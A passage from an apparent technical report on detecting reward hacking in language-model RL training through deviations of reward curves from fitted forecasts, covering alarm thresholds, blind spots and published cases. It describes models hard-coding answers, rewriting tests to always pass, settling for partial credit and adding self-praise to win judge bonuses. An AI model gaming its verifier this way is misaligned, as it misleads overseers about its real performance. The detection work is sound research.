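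The team can also use the artificial honest runs from which it built the band to set the alarm thresholds. It applies its chosen tests to each run and raises the thresholds until only 5% or 10% of the runs set off an alarm. This accounts for both the repeated looks and the shared error.

However, raising the threshold in this way removes much of the CUSUM's advantage. An error in the ceiling looks exactly like the small, lasting shift that a CUSUM is designed to detect, and more measurements won't distinguish the two. The slope test ignores a constant offset, so it helps late in a run, when the forecast is nearly flat. Earlier, a ceiling error makes the gap widen over time, which can trigger the slope test too.

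Smoothing the data creates another kind of dependence. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents to communicate and changed the reward halfway through. A detector that compared recent rewards with slightly older ones found the change in only one of three runs using raw rewards. After they averaged the rewards over eight episodes, the detector found the change about 104 episodes after it happened, but it had already produced about 298 false alarms. Neighbouring averages share seven of their eight episodes, which is probably one reason the detector mistook ordinary fluctuations for changes. A further processing step cut the false alarms to about 11 but lengthened the delay to about 251 episodes. The experiment used small agents, not language models, but it shows how strongly processing the rewards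 can affect an alarm.

### What an alarm is worth

The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how common hacking is. Assume that 5% of runs hack, that the alarm catches 80% of those runs and that it goes off in 10% of honest ones. These rates are only illustrative, as nobody has measured them for alarms based on reward curves. Out of 1,000 runs, they give:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
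| Hacking | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 alarms, 40 are real, so an alarm raises the probability of hacking from 5% to about 30%. That is enough reason to read some answers, but not to conclude that the model is cheating. Without an alarm, the probability falls to about 1.2%.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of runs hack. If 1% hacked, only about 7% of alarms would be real. If 25% hacked, which is the share of off-the-shelf models that learned to hack in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, about 73% would be real. The base rate also depends on the training recipe. By choosing the order of the training prompts, *SimHack* delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four simpler orderings. Prompt order could therefore determine whether a run of fixed length hacks before it ends.

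### Costs and the threshold

A lower threshold catches more hacking but interrupts more honest runs. Let π be the share of runs that hack, *M* the extra cost of missing a hack instead of catching it, and *F* the cost of pausing an honest run. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as

(extra share of hacking runs caught) / (extra share of honest runs paused) > (1 − π)*F* / (π*M*).

With π at 5%, the right side is 19*F*/*M*. If a missed hack is no worse than a needless pause, the team should lower the threshold only if the share of hacking runs caught grows at least 19 times as fast as the share of honest runs paused.

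The table below gives the best threshold for three cost ratios. It assumes the test gives each run a single score, and that scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in honest and hacking runs. For the alarm above to flag 80% of hacking runs and 10% of honest ones, the average scores of the two groups must be 2.12 standard deviations apart.

| Cost of a missed hack ÷ cost of a needless pause | Best threshold (standard deviations) | Hacking runs caught | Honest runs paused | Alarms that are real |
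|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 37% | 0.7% | 73% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 78% | 9% | 32% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 97% | 39% | 12% |

When missing a hack would be very harmful, the best threshold produces mostly false alarms. A team that judged its alarm only by the share of alerts that turned out to be hacks would set the threshold too high.

The compute lost to a pause is fairly easy to estimate. Khatri and colleagues used 80 GPUs for runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, so stopping for a day would leave 1,920 GPU-hours unused, or 12% of the run's total. A missed hack that spoiled the second half of the run would waste about four times as much compute. The total loss could be far greater if the team then released the model or used it to train others.

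Inspecting answers while training continues disrupts a run much less than pausing it, so inspection should have a lower threshold. The team could inspect answers after a small departure from the fitted curve and pause only if it finds hacks or the departure is very large. If inspection takes little enough effort, the team should also check some answers at regular intervals, even when the alarm hasn't gone off, because the alarm in the example misses one hacking run in five.

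### Deciding on the response in advance

Before the run starts, the team should write down what it will do if an alarm goes off. Otherwise, it may be tempted to explain the alarm away, especially late in an expensive run when the score is rising.

A reasonable plan is to save the current checkpoint and compare accepted answers from before and after the departure began. If a CUSUM set off the alarm, the last time the sum was zero gives a rough estimate of the start. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this comparison matters when a model grades answers against a list of criteria. An answer may read well on its own, and the shortcut may be visible only next to answers from an earlier checkpoint. To find the onset, the paper's detection agent inspects widely spaced checkpoints first and then narrows the search.

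The plan should also state how many hacks would lead the team to stop the run, and which checkpoint the team would return to. If a sample of 300 accepted answers contains no hacks, the team can let the run continue and record a false alarm. If the alarm went off because the curve's ceiling was too low, it will keep going off until the team sets a new baseline. The team can do this by extending the fitting window over the stretch it has just inspected and freezing the curve again.

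## When reward rises above the forecast

A hack raises the pass rate only if the model would otherwise have failed. How far a hacked run rises above its forecast therefore depends on both how many hacks there are and which answers they replace.

### How much overshoot hacking causes

Let *p* be the honest pass rate, the one the run would have without the exploit, and let *h* be the hack share. Assume for now that the verifier accepts every hack and that the forecast is exactly right.

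If hacks replace answers at random, a share *h* of the answers pass because they are hacks, and the other 1 − *h* pass at the honest rate. The measured pass rate is

*h* + (1 − *h*)*p* = *p* + *h*(1 − *p*),

so the excess is *h*(1 − *p*). If hacks replace only failures, every hack adds an accepted answer and the excess is *h*. If they replace only successes, each one swaps an accepted answer for another and the excess is zero.

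The table below assumes an honest pass rate of 0.60 and an alarm threshold 0.05 above the forecast, which is about three standard errors for a baseline taken from earlier runs.

| What the hacks replace | Excess | Hack share that sets off the alarm | True performance at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only failures | *h* | 5% | 0.60 |
| Answers at random | *h*(1 − *p*) | 12.5% | 0.525 |
| Only successes | 0 | Never | 0.60 − *h* |

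Strictly, "never" holds only up to a hack share of 60%, when the model has no correct answers left to replace.

In this calculation, each hack either turns a failure into an accepted answer or replaces a correct one. The excess and the loss of true performance therefore add up to *h*, so the alarm is least sensitive to the hacking that most reduces true performance. Under the broader definition of hacking in *SimHack*, the excess can be even smaller, because failed attempts to rig the tests earn nothing extra and correct code with rigged tests would have earned full reward anyway.

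The signal shrinks as the honest pass rate *p* nears 1, because the excess cannot exceed 1 − *p*. With random replacement, the alarm goes off at a hack share of 25% when the honest pass rate is 0.80, and at 50% when it is 0.90. At 0.95 every answer would have to be a hack, and above that hacking cannot set off the alarm. A team can recover some of the signal by separately tracking a fixed set of hard held-out prompts. On prompts with an honest pass rate of 0.20, a hack share of just over 6% is enough to set off the alarm.

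In real runs, the first hacks probably replace mostly failures, because GRPO gives an accepted answer more weight when few others in its group are accepted. If a hack is the only accepted answer in a group of 16, its weight is about +3.9. If 12 honest answers also pass, its weight is about +0.5. GRPO therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on prompts that the model can't solve. *SimHack* offers a similar explanation for why putting easy prompts first makes hacking start earlier. The hard prompts are then concentrated late in training, where correct answers are too rare to compete with the exploit. Once the exploit has spread to easier prompts, it also replaces successes, and the excess moves towards *h*(1 − *p*).

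Two of the assumptions make the alarm look more sensitive than it is. If the verifier accepts only 90% of hacks, the excess under random replacement falls to *h*(0.90 − *p*), and the alarm goes off at a hack share of about 17% instead of 12.5%. The model may also stop improving at the real task once it starts to hack. If its honest pass rate stalls at 0.55 while the forecast is 0.60, the alarm doesn't go off until the hack share reaches 22%.

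### How much warning the alarm gives

Hacking can spread quickly because each rewarded hack makes further hacks more likely. In a simple model, the odds of hacking, *h*/(1 − *h*), double at regular intervals. If they start at 1 in 1,000 and double every 20 steps, the odds after *t* steps are 2<sup>*t*/20</sup>/1,000. The table shows the result for random replacement and an honest pass rate of 0.60.

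| Step | Hack share | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.000 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.012 |
| 143 | 12.5% | 0.050 |
| 199 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 300 | 97% | 0.39 |

If the team evaluates the model every 100 steps, as Khatri and colleagues did, the measurement at step 100 looks normal. The next one comes at step 200, when half of all rollouts are already hacks.

The run takes 56 steps (20 × log<sub>2</sub> 7) to get from the alarm level to a hack share of one half, regardless of the starting odds. To be sure of at least one measurement in that period, the team has to evaluate at least every 56 steps, and more often if its test needs several high readings in a row. The period gets shorter as the honest pass rate rises. At a pass rate of 0.80 it is 32 steps, and at 0.90 the alarm goes off only when half of the rollouts are hacks.

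Training reward is logged at every step. Averaging it over ten steps reduces prompt-sampling noise from about 0.05 to about 0.016, which is precise enough for a rough second alarm.

Real exploits don't double at regular intervals. Moya and colleagues derived the growth rate of the ratio of hacks to correct answers, assuming a fixed verifier and infinitely small training steps. The rate has two parts. One, which they call leakage, is positive if updates that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. The other is never negative and grows with the share of accepted answers that are hacks, so hacking tends to reinforce itself. If leakage is negative, an exploit can shrink when it is rare but grow when it is more common.

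Chance also matters early on. The standard recipe in *SimHack* samples 256 answers per step, so an exploit with a 1 in 1,000 chance per answer appears about once every four steps. A model that hacked more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach a hack share of one half than a model that hacked less, so a low starting rate is not a reason to evaluate less often. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from an AI company, argues that hacking is a problem of training dynamics as well as of badly specified rewards.

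### Finding out what caused an overshoot

A team can't tell from an overshoot alone which answers caused it, and Moya and colleagues prove that the team can't reliably identify them from the training log either. It can get other evidence by regrading a sample of answers, reading the newly rewarded ones, and checking which prompts gained reward.

Regrading a small sample of accepted answers can test whether hacking fully explains the overshoot. Hacking can't raise the pass rate by more than the share of all answers that are accepted hacks. If the measured pass rate is 0.65 and the forecast is 0.60, hacks must make up at least 0.05/0.65, or 7.7%, of accepted answers to explain the whole gap. At that share, a random sample of 40 accepted answers would have only a 4% chance of containing no hacks. Finding none in the sample is good evidence that something else caused at least part of the overshoot,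 provided the regrading would catch the exploit.

An imperfect grader requires a larger sample. If the grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, the team should compare how often it rejects answers that the training verifier accepted before and after the overshoot began. The team would need about 230 of these answers from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The grader should also have different weaknesses from the training verifier, which is why Mahmoud and colleagues chose their three judges from different model families.

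Reading the model's answers shows how it earned the extra reward. In *SimHack*, one model that had to count the ways of colouring a grid wrote a program that returned memorised answers for three grid sizes and zero for every other size. Programs that passed only the example tests in this setting were at first more often flawed but genuine attempts than hard-coded answers, but hard-coded answers eventually became dominant. A reader should therefore look for rare tricks as well as common mistakes.

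The pattern of gains across prompts can also help distinguish an exploit from honest learning. If an exploit works equally well on every prompt, a prompt with honest pass rate *p*<sub>*i*</sub> gains *h*(1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>), so the gain is largest on prompts the model could never solve and close to zero on those it nearly always solved. Honest learning usually helps more on prompts the model already solves sometimes, since GRPO learns nothing from a prompt on which every answer fails.

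Cheng and colleagues recorded this pattern of legitimate improvement on CodeContests, a set of 377 programming problems. Training on maths and code raised the average success rate from 19.7% to 31.6%. Only 12 problems went from no correct answers in 1,024 attempts to at least one. Even if the trained model had solved those 12 every time, they would account for 3.2 percentage points of the 11.9-point gain.

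A large gain on a previously unsolved prompt is a reason to read the answers, but doesn't prove that the model is hacking. On one planning problem about moving coloured boxes, a Gemma model in the same paper went from 0 correct answers in 1,024 attempts to 749, and its plans did deliver the boxes. No successes in 16 attempts is compatible with a true pass rate of up to 17%, so the team should pool earlier answers from several checkpoints before calling a prompt unsolved.

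### Honest causes of an overshoot

The most likely cause other than hacking is a fitted ceiling that is too low, as in the two-curve example. The best check is regrading with an independent grader. If the run has reached 0.65 instead of 0.60 without hacking, the independent score will also have risen by about 0.05. If hacks replaced only failures, that score would stay at 0.60, and if they replaced successes and failures at random, it would fall to 0.525.

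A run may also keep gaining steadily with each doubling of compute after its sigmoid forecast levels off, like the maths-only run of Cheng and colleagues. That run's log-linear fit on AIME 2024 rises by about 3.9 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, a run would set off an alarm at 0.05 about 1.3 doublings after its forecast flattened. Khatri and colleagues also saw a long, nearly linear rise with CISPO, the loss function they adopted for their standard recipe. To distinguish steady growth from a fast-spreading exploit, the team can plot the pass rate against the logarithm of compute. Steady growth continues in a straight line, while the exploit bends the curve upwards. The curve's shape is only a first indication, which regrading should confirm.

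An upward bend can also reflect real improvement, if the model has learned a new strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports long periods with almost no reward, followed by an abrupt jump in the share of problems fully solved. The jumps occurred in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on programming puzzles and simulations of bouncing balls, and in a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model trained on another set of puzzles. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for training on a mix of short and long problems. While the model still fails the long problems, practice on the short ones keeps improving its internal features, even after reward on them has levelled off. Once the features are good enough for the model to earn visible reward on the long problems, it masters them quickly.

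On a graph, a jump in reward from a better method looks like an exploit taking over, so the team has to read the answers. In one coding problem studied by Cheng and colleagues, the model had to find where one pattern occurs close to another. All 16 answers sampled before training compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 sampled afterwards used binary search, which is faster and legitimate. The team can also check which problems improved, since binary search helps only on problems that call for it, while a rigged test function can earn reward on unrelated ones.

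A change of data, answer length or batch size is the easiest cause to check, because the team can look it up. If the rise began at the same time as a change, the team can use the new settings to re-evaluate the last checkpoint from before the change. If 10% of answers were failing because they ran over the length limit, and the model would have solved 60% of those prompts with more room, lifting the limit would immediately add about 0.06 to the pass rate without any learning. A new batch size or new training data takes effect only through further training, so the team should instead regrade answers from before and after the change.

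A check for reward hacking should regrade answers to the held-out prompts instead of relying on outside benchmarks. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with smaller batches stopped improving early on outside benchmarks while their held-out pass rate kept rising. Hacking could produce the same pattern, though it is unlikely to explain these maths runs.

The damped-spring model predicts that reward might rise above its plateau and swing back if updates are too large or rely on answers from an outdated copy of the model being trained. Ghosh and colleagues suggest watching the size of the gradient and the largest ratio between the probability that the current model gives an answer and the probability that the copy which wrote it gave. If outdated answers are the problem, the ratio should increase before the gradient does. In their runs, which showed no instability, the ratio stayed between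 about 2.3 and 2.9.

Oscillation is probably rare with moderately stale answers. Khatri and colleagues let training run up to eight steps ahead of the copy of the model that wrote the answers, and their pass rates still followed the forecasts closely. An oscillating run should also fall back below its plateau, which isn't expected after a successful exploit. The team can check without waiting by regrading a sample of answers, since true performance rises and falls with measured reward when the oscillation doesn't involve an exploit.

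### Two blind spots

Some hacking never produces an overshoot, because an exploit that is present from the start becomes part of the baseline. Suppose honest performance follows a sigmoid *R*(*C*) and a constant share *h* of answers are hacks that replace others at random. The measured pass rate is then

*h* + (1 − *h*)*R*(*C*),

which is another sigmoid with the same steepness and midpoint. Only the starting pass rate and the ceiling change. With a hack share of 20%, a run that should rise from 0.35 towards 0.61 appears to rise from 0.48 towards 0.69, while true performance levels off at 0.49. The sigmoid fits the hacked run exactly as well as the honest one, so the residuals contain no trace of the exploit.

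If the share of hacks grows, reward can rise smoothly whether correctness rises or falls. Moya and colleagues simulated simple one-step decision problems in which hacks made up 10%, 30% or 50% of accepted answers at the start. Measured reward rose in all three cases. Correctness also rose in the 10% case, but it rose and then fell in the 30% case and fell throughout in the 50% case. Their language model began with 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers, and ended with almost every answer accepted and almost none correct. A team could catch an exploit like this by inspecting the model's answers before training.

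The alarm can also miss an exploit that grows as slowly as honest learning. Suppose the odds of hacking start at 1 in 1,000, as before, but double every 1,000 steps, in a run as long as the 7,400-step one by Khatri and colleagues. With random replacement and an honest pass rate of 0.60, the excess reaches 0.05 at about step 7,160. By the end of the run, 14% of answers are hacks and true performance has fallen to 0.51, but the run has been above the alarm level for only two or three evaluations. If the forecast were just 0.01 too high, the alarm would not go off.

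Slow growth of this kind does occur. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models trained on it learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the habit of hacking from one problem to another. An exploit that a model must relearn for each problem would spread gradually, much as ordinary skill does.

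An exploit may also spread slowly because it has only a small advantage. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses verifiers that make random errors and shows that wrong answers take over whenever the verifier accepts them more often than correct ones. Training on programming tasks with artificial grading errors reproduced this tipping point. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 93% of wrong ones, a model that starts with half its answers correct has a pass rate of 0.915. When all its answers are wrong, its pass rate is 0.93. This increase of 0.015 is well below the alarm level.

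## When reward flattens early

When reward levels off earlier than forecast, the height of the plateau is a better clue to the cause than its timing, because plateaus with different causes can begin at the same step. If reward flattens near the maximum, an exploit may now work on almost every prompt. Training has usually stalled for a technical reason if the plateau is well short of the maximum and below the forecast.

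### Plateaus near the maximum

An exploit that earns full reward on every prompt pushes the pass rate close to 1, where it must level off. In the coding environments of *SimHack*, an answer that compiles and satisfies the loophole earns a reward of 3.5, the same as a correct solution. Average reward therefore approaches the same maximum whether exploits or correct solutions take over. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) shows this pattern on two reasoning tasks with loopholes, where training accuracy climbed steeply while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated.

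The overshoot alarm will often go off first, because a run with a forecast ceiling of 0.61 must pass 0.61 before it reaches 0.99. A high plateau is most useful as a separate sign when the exploit spread before the fitting window closed, or when the forecast ceiling was already close to 1.

Reward can plateau at a high value without reward hacking if the prompts are easy. A rough test is to compare the plateau with the verifier's error rate. If 5% of the prompts have wrong reference answers or broken tests, a model that solves the tasks as intended should level off at about 0.95, and a pass rate of 0.99 would be hard to explain without hacking.

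### How the learning signal disappears

GRPO learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt. If the model's pass rate on a prompt is *p* and it writes *G* answers, the probability that all of them get the same grade is

*p*<sup>*G*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*G*</sup>.

| Pass rate on the prompt | No signal with 4 answers | No signal with 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12.5% | under 0.01% |
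| 0.80 or 0.20 | 41% | 3% |
| 0.90 or 0.10 | 66% | 19% |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 81% | 44% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 96% | 85% |

The formula treats success and failure alike, so learning slows on prompts that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. This happens whether or not the accepted answers are correct. Once an exploit works on 99% of attempts, 85% of groups of 16 provide no signal, and in those groups reward doesn't push the model towards the exploit or away from it. Only a drift penalty, if the recipe has one, still pulls the model back.

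Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, tested how much of such a plateau comes from the missing signal. They trained two Qwen models on about 4,300 maths problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. Standard GRPO raised the average score on eight benchmarks by 0.8 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 3.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter one. The researchers then replaced two of the eight answers in each group with wrong solutions that they had asked the model to write. With the same training problems, the gains rose to 3.4 and 5.5 points, so the models had still had room to improve.

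A plateau's average height doesn't show whether the learning signal has run out. A pass rate of 0.60 could mean that the model solves every prompt 60% of the time, so almost every group of 16 contains both successes and failures. It could also mean that the model always solves 60% of the prompts and never solves the rest, which leaves nothing to learn from. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the share of prompts whose responses all get the same reward, which can distinguish a run that has reached its natural plateau from one that has lost its learning signal. The distinction is imperfect because a run that has mastered most of its prompts also has many groups with identical rewards, so it helps to count all-accepted and all-rejected groups separately.

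Some recipes hide the problem by removing these groups. The standard recipe of Khatri and colleagues leaves them out of the loss, which raised the ceiling in their tests. But if half of the 48 prompts in a batch have answers with identical rewards, the model learns from only 384 of its 768 answers. A team should record the share of these groups before the filter removes them.

### Ordinary causes of a low plateau

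Low numerical precision can lower the ceiling. Large training systems use one set of software to write answers and another to update the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio between these probabilities, so small mismatches distort it. Khatri and colleagues reduced the mismatch by computing the last layer in 32-bit precision, which raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The effect of a precision fault depends on the rest of the recipe. The same fix made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter model trained with their full recipe, although it helped the larger Llama-4 Scout.

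The clipping setting limits how much an update can change the probability of a token. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the ceiling rose as Khatri and colleagues loosened the upper limit, then fell when they loosened it too far. This is why raising the limit from 0.26 to 0.27 could lower the pass rate by 0.05. CISPO, the loss in their standard recipe, gave nearly the same results with limits of 4, 5 and 8, so a clipping fault is a poor explanation for a stalled CISPO run, though a plausible one for a stalled DAPO run.

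Both faults usually act from the first step, so a curve fitted to the run itself will already have the lower ceiling, and the run will follow its forecast. The shortfall shows up only against a baseline from earlier runs, such as those from before a software update changed the precision without anyone noticing.

Truncation, in which answers reach the length limit before they are finished, can start partway through a run and make it deviate from its forecast. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments with 768 answers per batch, truncation rates of 10 to 15% typically destabilised training. Performance then declined and did not recover until the researchers intervened.

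| Run | Truncated answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Early baseline recipe | Over 10% | Unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours |
| GRPO comparison | Rising | Unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours |
| Standard recipe | Under 5% for over 90% of training | Stable |
| 2,048 answers per batch | Up to about 7% | Stable |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens) | Brief rise to about 4%, then under 2% | Stable |
| Llama-4 Scout | Under 2% | Stable |

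Training with the larger batch probably withstood more truncation because each batch still contained plenty of finished answers to learn from. These observations come from a handful of runs, so 10% is reasonable only as a warning level.

Truncation also lowers the pass rate directly. A rise in truncation from 2% to 12% can lower it by about 0.06, as much as lifting the length limit can add without any learning. A drop of that size is enough to trigger an alarm set 0.05 below the forecast. If the pass rate among finished answers is still close to its earlier level, truncation probably explains most of the gap.

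### Stalls that the fitted curve misses

The pass rate on held-out problems like those in training can keep rising even after the model stops improving on other kinds of problems. This happened in the smaller-batch runs of Khatri and colleagues. Larger batches avoided the stall.

A monitor that tracks only the fitted curve would show the run as healthy. To catch this kind of stall, a team needs to plot at least one outside benchmark separately.

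### Settling for partial credit

Hacking normally raises measured reward, but it could also produce a low plateau if the verifier gives partial credit. A model might learn to collect a small, easy reward and stop attempting the full task. Under the staged reward in *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a valid Python program earns 0.2, one that runs without an error earns 0.4, and one that also prints something earns 0.6. The remaining 0.4 depends on passing tests. If a model always wrote a program that printed the same word, its reward would level off at about 0.6.

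GRPO can give a small reward as much weight as a large one because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight of 16 programs crash and earn nothing, while the other eight run but give wrong answers and earn 0.2. The running programs get a weight of +1, the same as if they had earned full reward. If a correct program that earns 1 replaces one of them, it gets about +3.5 and the other running programs get only +0.2. Partial credit therefore dominates mainly on prompts that the model almost never solves.

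Once every answer to such a prompt earns 0.2, the model gets no training signal from it and can get stuck. If the model solves the prompt once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 32 answers has a 3% chance of containing a success.

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) report the closest published case in *Agnostics*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs in Lua, a less common programming language, and gave a reward of 0.2 for code that ran without errors but produced the wrong output. The reward from partial credit grew faster than the reward from correct solutions. The model often called its answer a "draft" and submitted a program that ignored the problem, for instance by printing "0".

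On 105 held-out problems, two runs with partial credit solved 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for a model trained without it. The difference was smaller on a second benchmark, where the runs with partial credit scored 18.6% and 20.2% and the model without it scored 23.0%. Other runs without partial credit scored as low as 19.4% on that benchmark, so the smaller gap could be partly due to chance.

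These results show that a partial-credit exploit can hold back true performance, and it could hold back measured reward too. If the two runs solved 14.5% on average and every other program earned 0.2, their average reward would be about 0.32. Under the same scoring, the model trained without partial credit would match that if 34% of its programs ran but gave wrong answers, and exceed it if more did. But Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues did not fit a curve or compare the runs with a forecast. No published run appears to show reward following its forecast and then flattening below it because of partial credit.

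Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, describe a milder, related problem. They trained models to rewrite GPU programs to run faster. A correct program earned 1 plus its speedup factor, with the factor capped at 3. A correct program that ran as fast as the original therefore earned 2 out of a possible 4, and one that was 20% faster earned only 2.2. The share of programs that were correct and at least as fast as the original rose steadily, but the share that were at least 20% faster levelled off after about 100 steps. The researchers call this "lazy optimization" and distinguish it from hacking because the programs work.

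### When a stall comes before a hack

A low plateau may also mean that hacking is about to start. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on medium and hard coding problems and let them overwrite the tests. Over the first ten steps, many answers contained rewritten tests, but most failed because the model's own solution could not pass them. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then returned to rewriting the tests, this time as print statements that always passed, and hacking became dominant. Both models showed this pattern on all five random seeds.

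The models seem to have returned to hacking because they earned too little reward from legitimate solutions. On easier problems, one of the models kept solving them legitimately and never went back to the exploit. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, hacking returned sooner. A stall with a cause unrelated to hacking, such as a precision fault, might therefore make hacking more likely by making correct answers rarer.

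The whole sequence took about 25 steps, so a team that evaluated every 100 steps would miss the low stretch and would have to watch the training reward to catch it.

### How strong a sign it is

A low plateau is much weaker evidence of hacking than an overshoot. A successful exploit tends to raise measured reward and can lower it only under fairly special conditions, whereas ordinary training faults often lower it. Suppose, again using invented rates, 20% of honest runs and 10% of hacking runs stall below their forecast. If 5% of all runs involve hacking, a stall would lower the probability of hacking from 5% to about 2.6%, while the overshoot alarm in the earlier example raised it to 30%.

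An early plateau is stronger evidence of an anomaly if the verifier gives partial credit and average reward levels off near one of the partial-credit values. On difficult prompts, a plateau near the maximum reward is about as suspicious as an overshoot.

### What to check first

Most of the likely causes leave traces in the training log, so a team can rule them out before paying for a second grader:

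1. **Height of the plateau.** If reward is near the maximum, go straight to regrading. If it is near a partial-credit value, plot each part of the reward separately.
2. **Truncation rate.** A rate that is above 10% or climbing is a likely cause. Compare the pass rate among finished answers with its level before the stall.
3. **Share of prompts with identical rewards.** If most groups are identical, the model has little left to learn from. If most are mixed, the signal is still there, and precision and clipping are the next things to examine.
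4. **Entropy.** This measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Ghosh and colleagues regard a fall after reward has levelled off as fairly harmless, but a fall beforehand as a sign that the model is settling on a few answers too soon. Entropy is weak evidence by itself. Khatri and colleagues found almost identical entropy curves for batches of 768 and 2,048 answers, although the larger batch performed much better on outside benchmarks.
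5. **Regraded samples.** Regrade accepted answers as for an overshoot, and read some rejected and partly rewarded ones too. Failed attempts to rewrite the tests, like those in the first ten steps of Wu and Tang's runs, appear only among answers that did not earn full reward.

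## How the method fares on runs with known hacking

A direct test of the method would freeze a forecast early in a run, let the model hack, and check whether the method raised an alarm. The nearest published use, by Ghosh and colleagues, compares two fitted curves from the same run, and its runs were not labelled for hacking. Other studies tracked hacking or true performance throughout training but were not designed to forecast measured reward. We can therefore only infer whether the method would have raised an alarm in their runs, based on what they published about when hacking began, the scores and the shapes of the curves.

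### Comparing the training and held-out curves

Ghosh and colleagues expect training reward and held-out reward to level off together in a healthy run. If held-out reward lags behind, they read the lag as reward hacking. They fit the three-phase curve to each series and use the fitted start *R*<sub>0</sub> and plateau *R*<sub>∞</sub> to calculate a progress variable,

*u*(*t*) = (*R*(*t*) − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (*R*<sub>∞</sub> − *R*<sub>0</sub>),

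which goes from 0 at the start to 1 at the plateau. They then plot held-out progress against training progress. A healthy run stays on the diagonal, and a lagging run bends below it.

To find out when the lag begins, they also compare rates. If reward approaches its plateau exponentially, −log(*R*<sub>∞</sub> − *R*(*t*)) rises in a straight line, and the slope λ is the rate at which the remaining gap closes. They estimate this slope for both series in a moving window and calculate

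ρ(*t*) = λ<sub>eval</sub>(*t*) / |λ<sub>train</sub>(*t*)|.

A run counts as healthy when the ratio ρ is near 1 and as hacking when ρ falls towards 0. If ρ stayed at 0.5, held-out reward would have completed half its rise by the time training reward had completed three-quarters of its own. The ratio becomes meaningless late in training, when training reward has almost stopped rising.

The experiment covered three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K's grade-school maths problems with 4 or 16 answers per prompt and two seeds for each combination. With 4 answers, Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat were well below the diagonal, and ρ stayed under 1 throughout. The healthiest run by this test was that of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 16 answers, where ρ was close to 1 over the middle 80% of training.

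The lag is the only evidence that the two lagging models were hacking, and it has more ordinary explanations. The verifier compared final answers with known solutions, which leaves little to exploit. Training lasted two epochs, so the models could have memorised some answers, which would raise training reward but not held-out reward. The held-out fits with 4 answers per prompt were also poor, which Ghosh and colleagues blame on sparse logging, and those fits supply the plateaus used to calculate *u*. For example, if held-out reward rises from 0.30 to a true plateau of 0.60 but the fit puts the plateau at 0.70, progress will stop at 0.75 and a healthy run will seem to lag by 0.25.

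The effect of group size is also weak evidence against hacking. Using 16 answers per prompt moved the runs closer to the diagonal, whereas in *SimHack* more answers per prompt tended to make hacking start sooner. The evidence is weak because the tasks were different, but noisy training and poor fits explain the pattern at least as well as an exploit does.

The test can also miss real hacking. The same verifier grades the training and held-out prompts, so an exploit that works on both raises both curves together. Rescaling also hides differences in how much each reward improves. If training reward rises from 0.30 to 0.90 while held-out reward rises at the same relative pace from 0.30 to only 0.45, the run stays on the diagonal. A run can stay on the diagonal even when its held-out score falls, because a fitted plateau below the starting score makes *u* rise from 0 to 1 as the score drops.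 A team could use a second grader's scores for the held-out curve, but it should then look at the unscaled scores too.

### Hacking that would probably set off an alarm

The runs where the method seems most likely to detect hacking come from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which deliberately builds an exploit into the reward. In its training environment, CHERRL, an AI judge scores each answer against a list of criteria, and another judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a particular feature, such as praise for itself. Training uses the sum, but the researchers record the clean score and the bonus separately.

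They trained Qwen3-4B with four such features on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. Six of the eight runs ended in hacking. In the other two, the model may have produced the rewarded feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

The researchers dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had each passed a threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The range of results across all 12 pairs indicates how abruptly hacking took hold.

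| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 |
| HealthBench | Kindly closing phrases | 68 | 68–79 |

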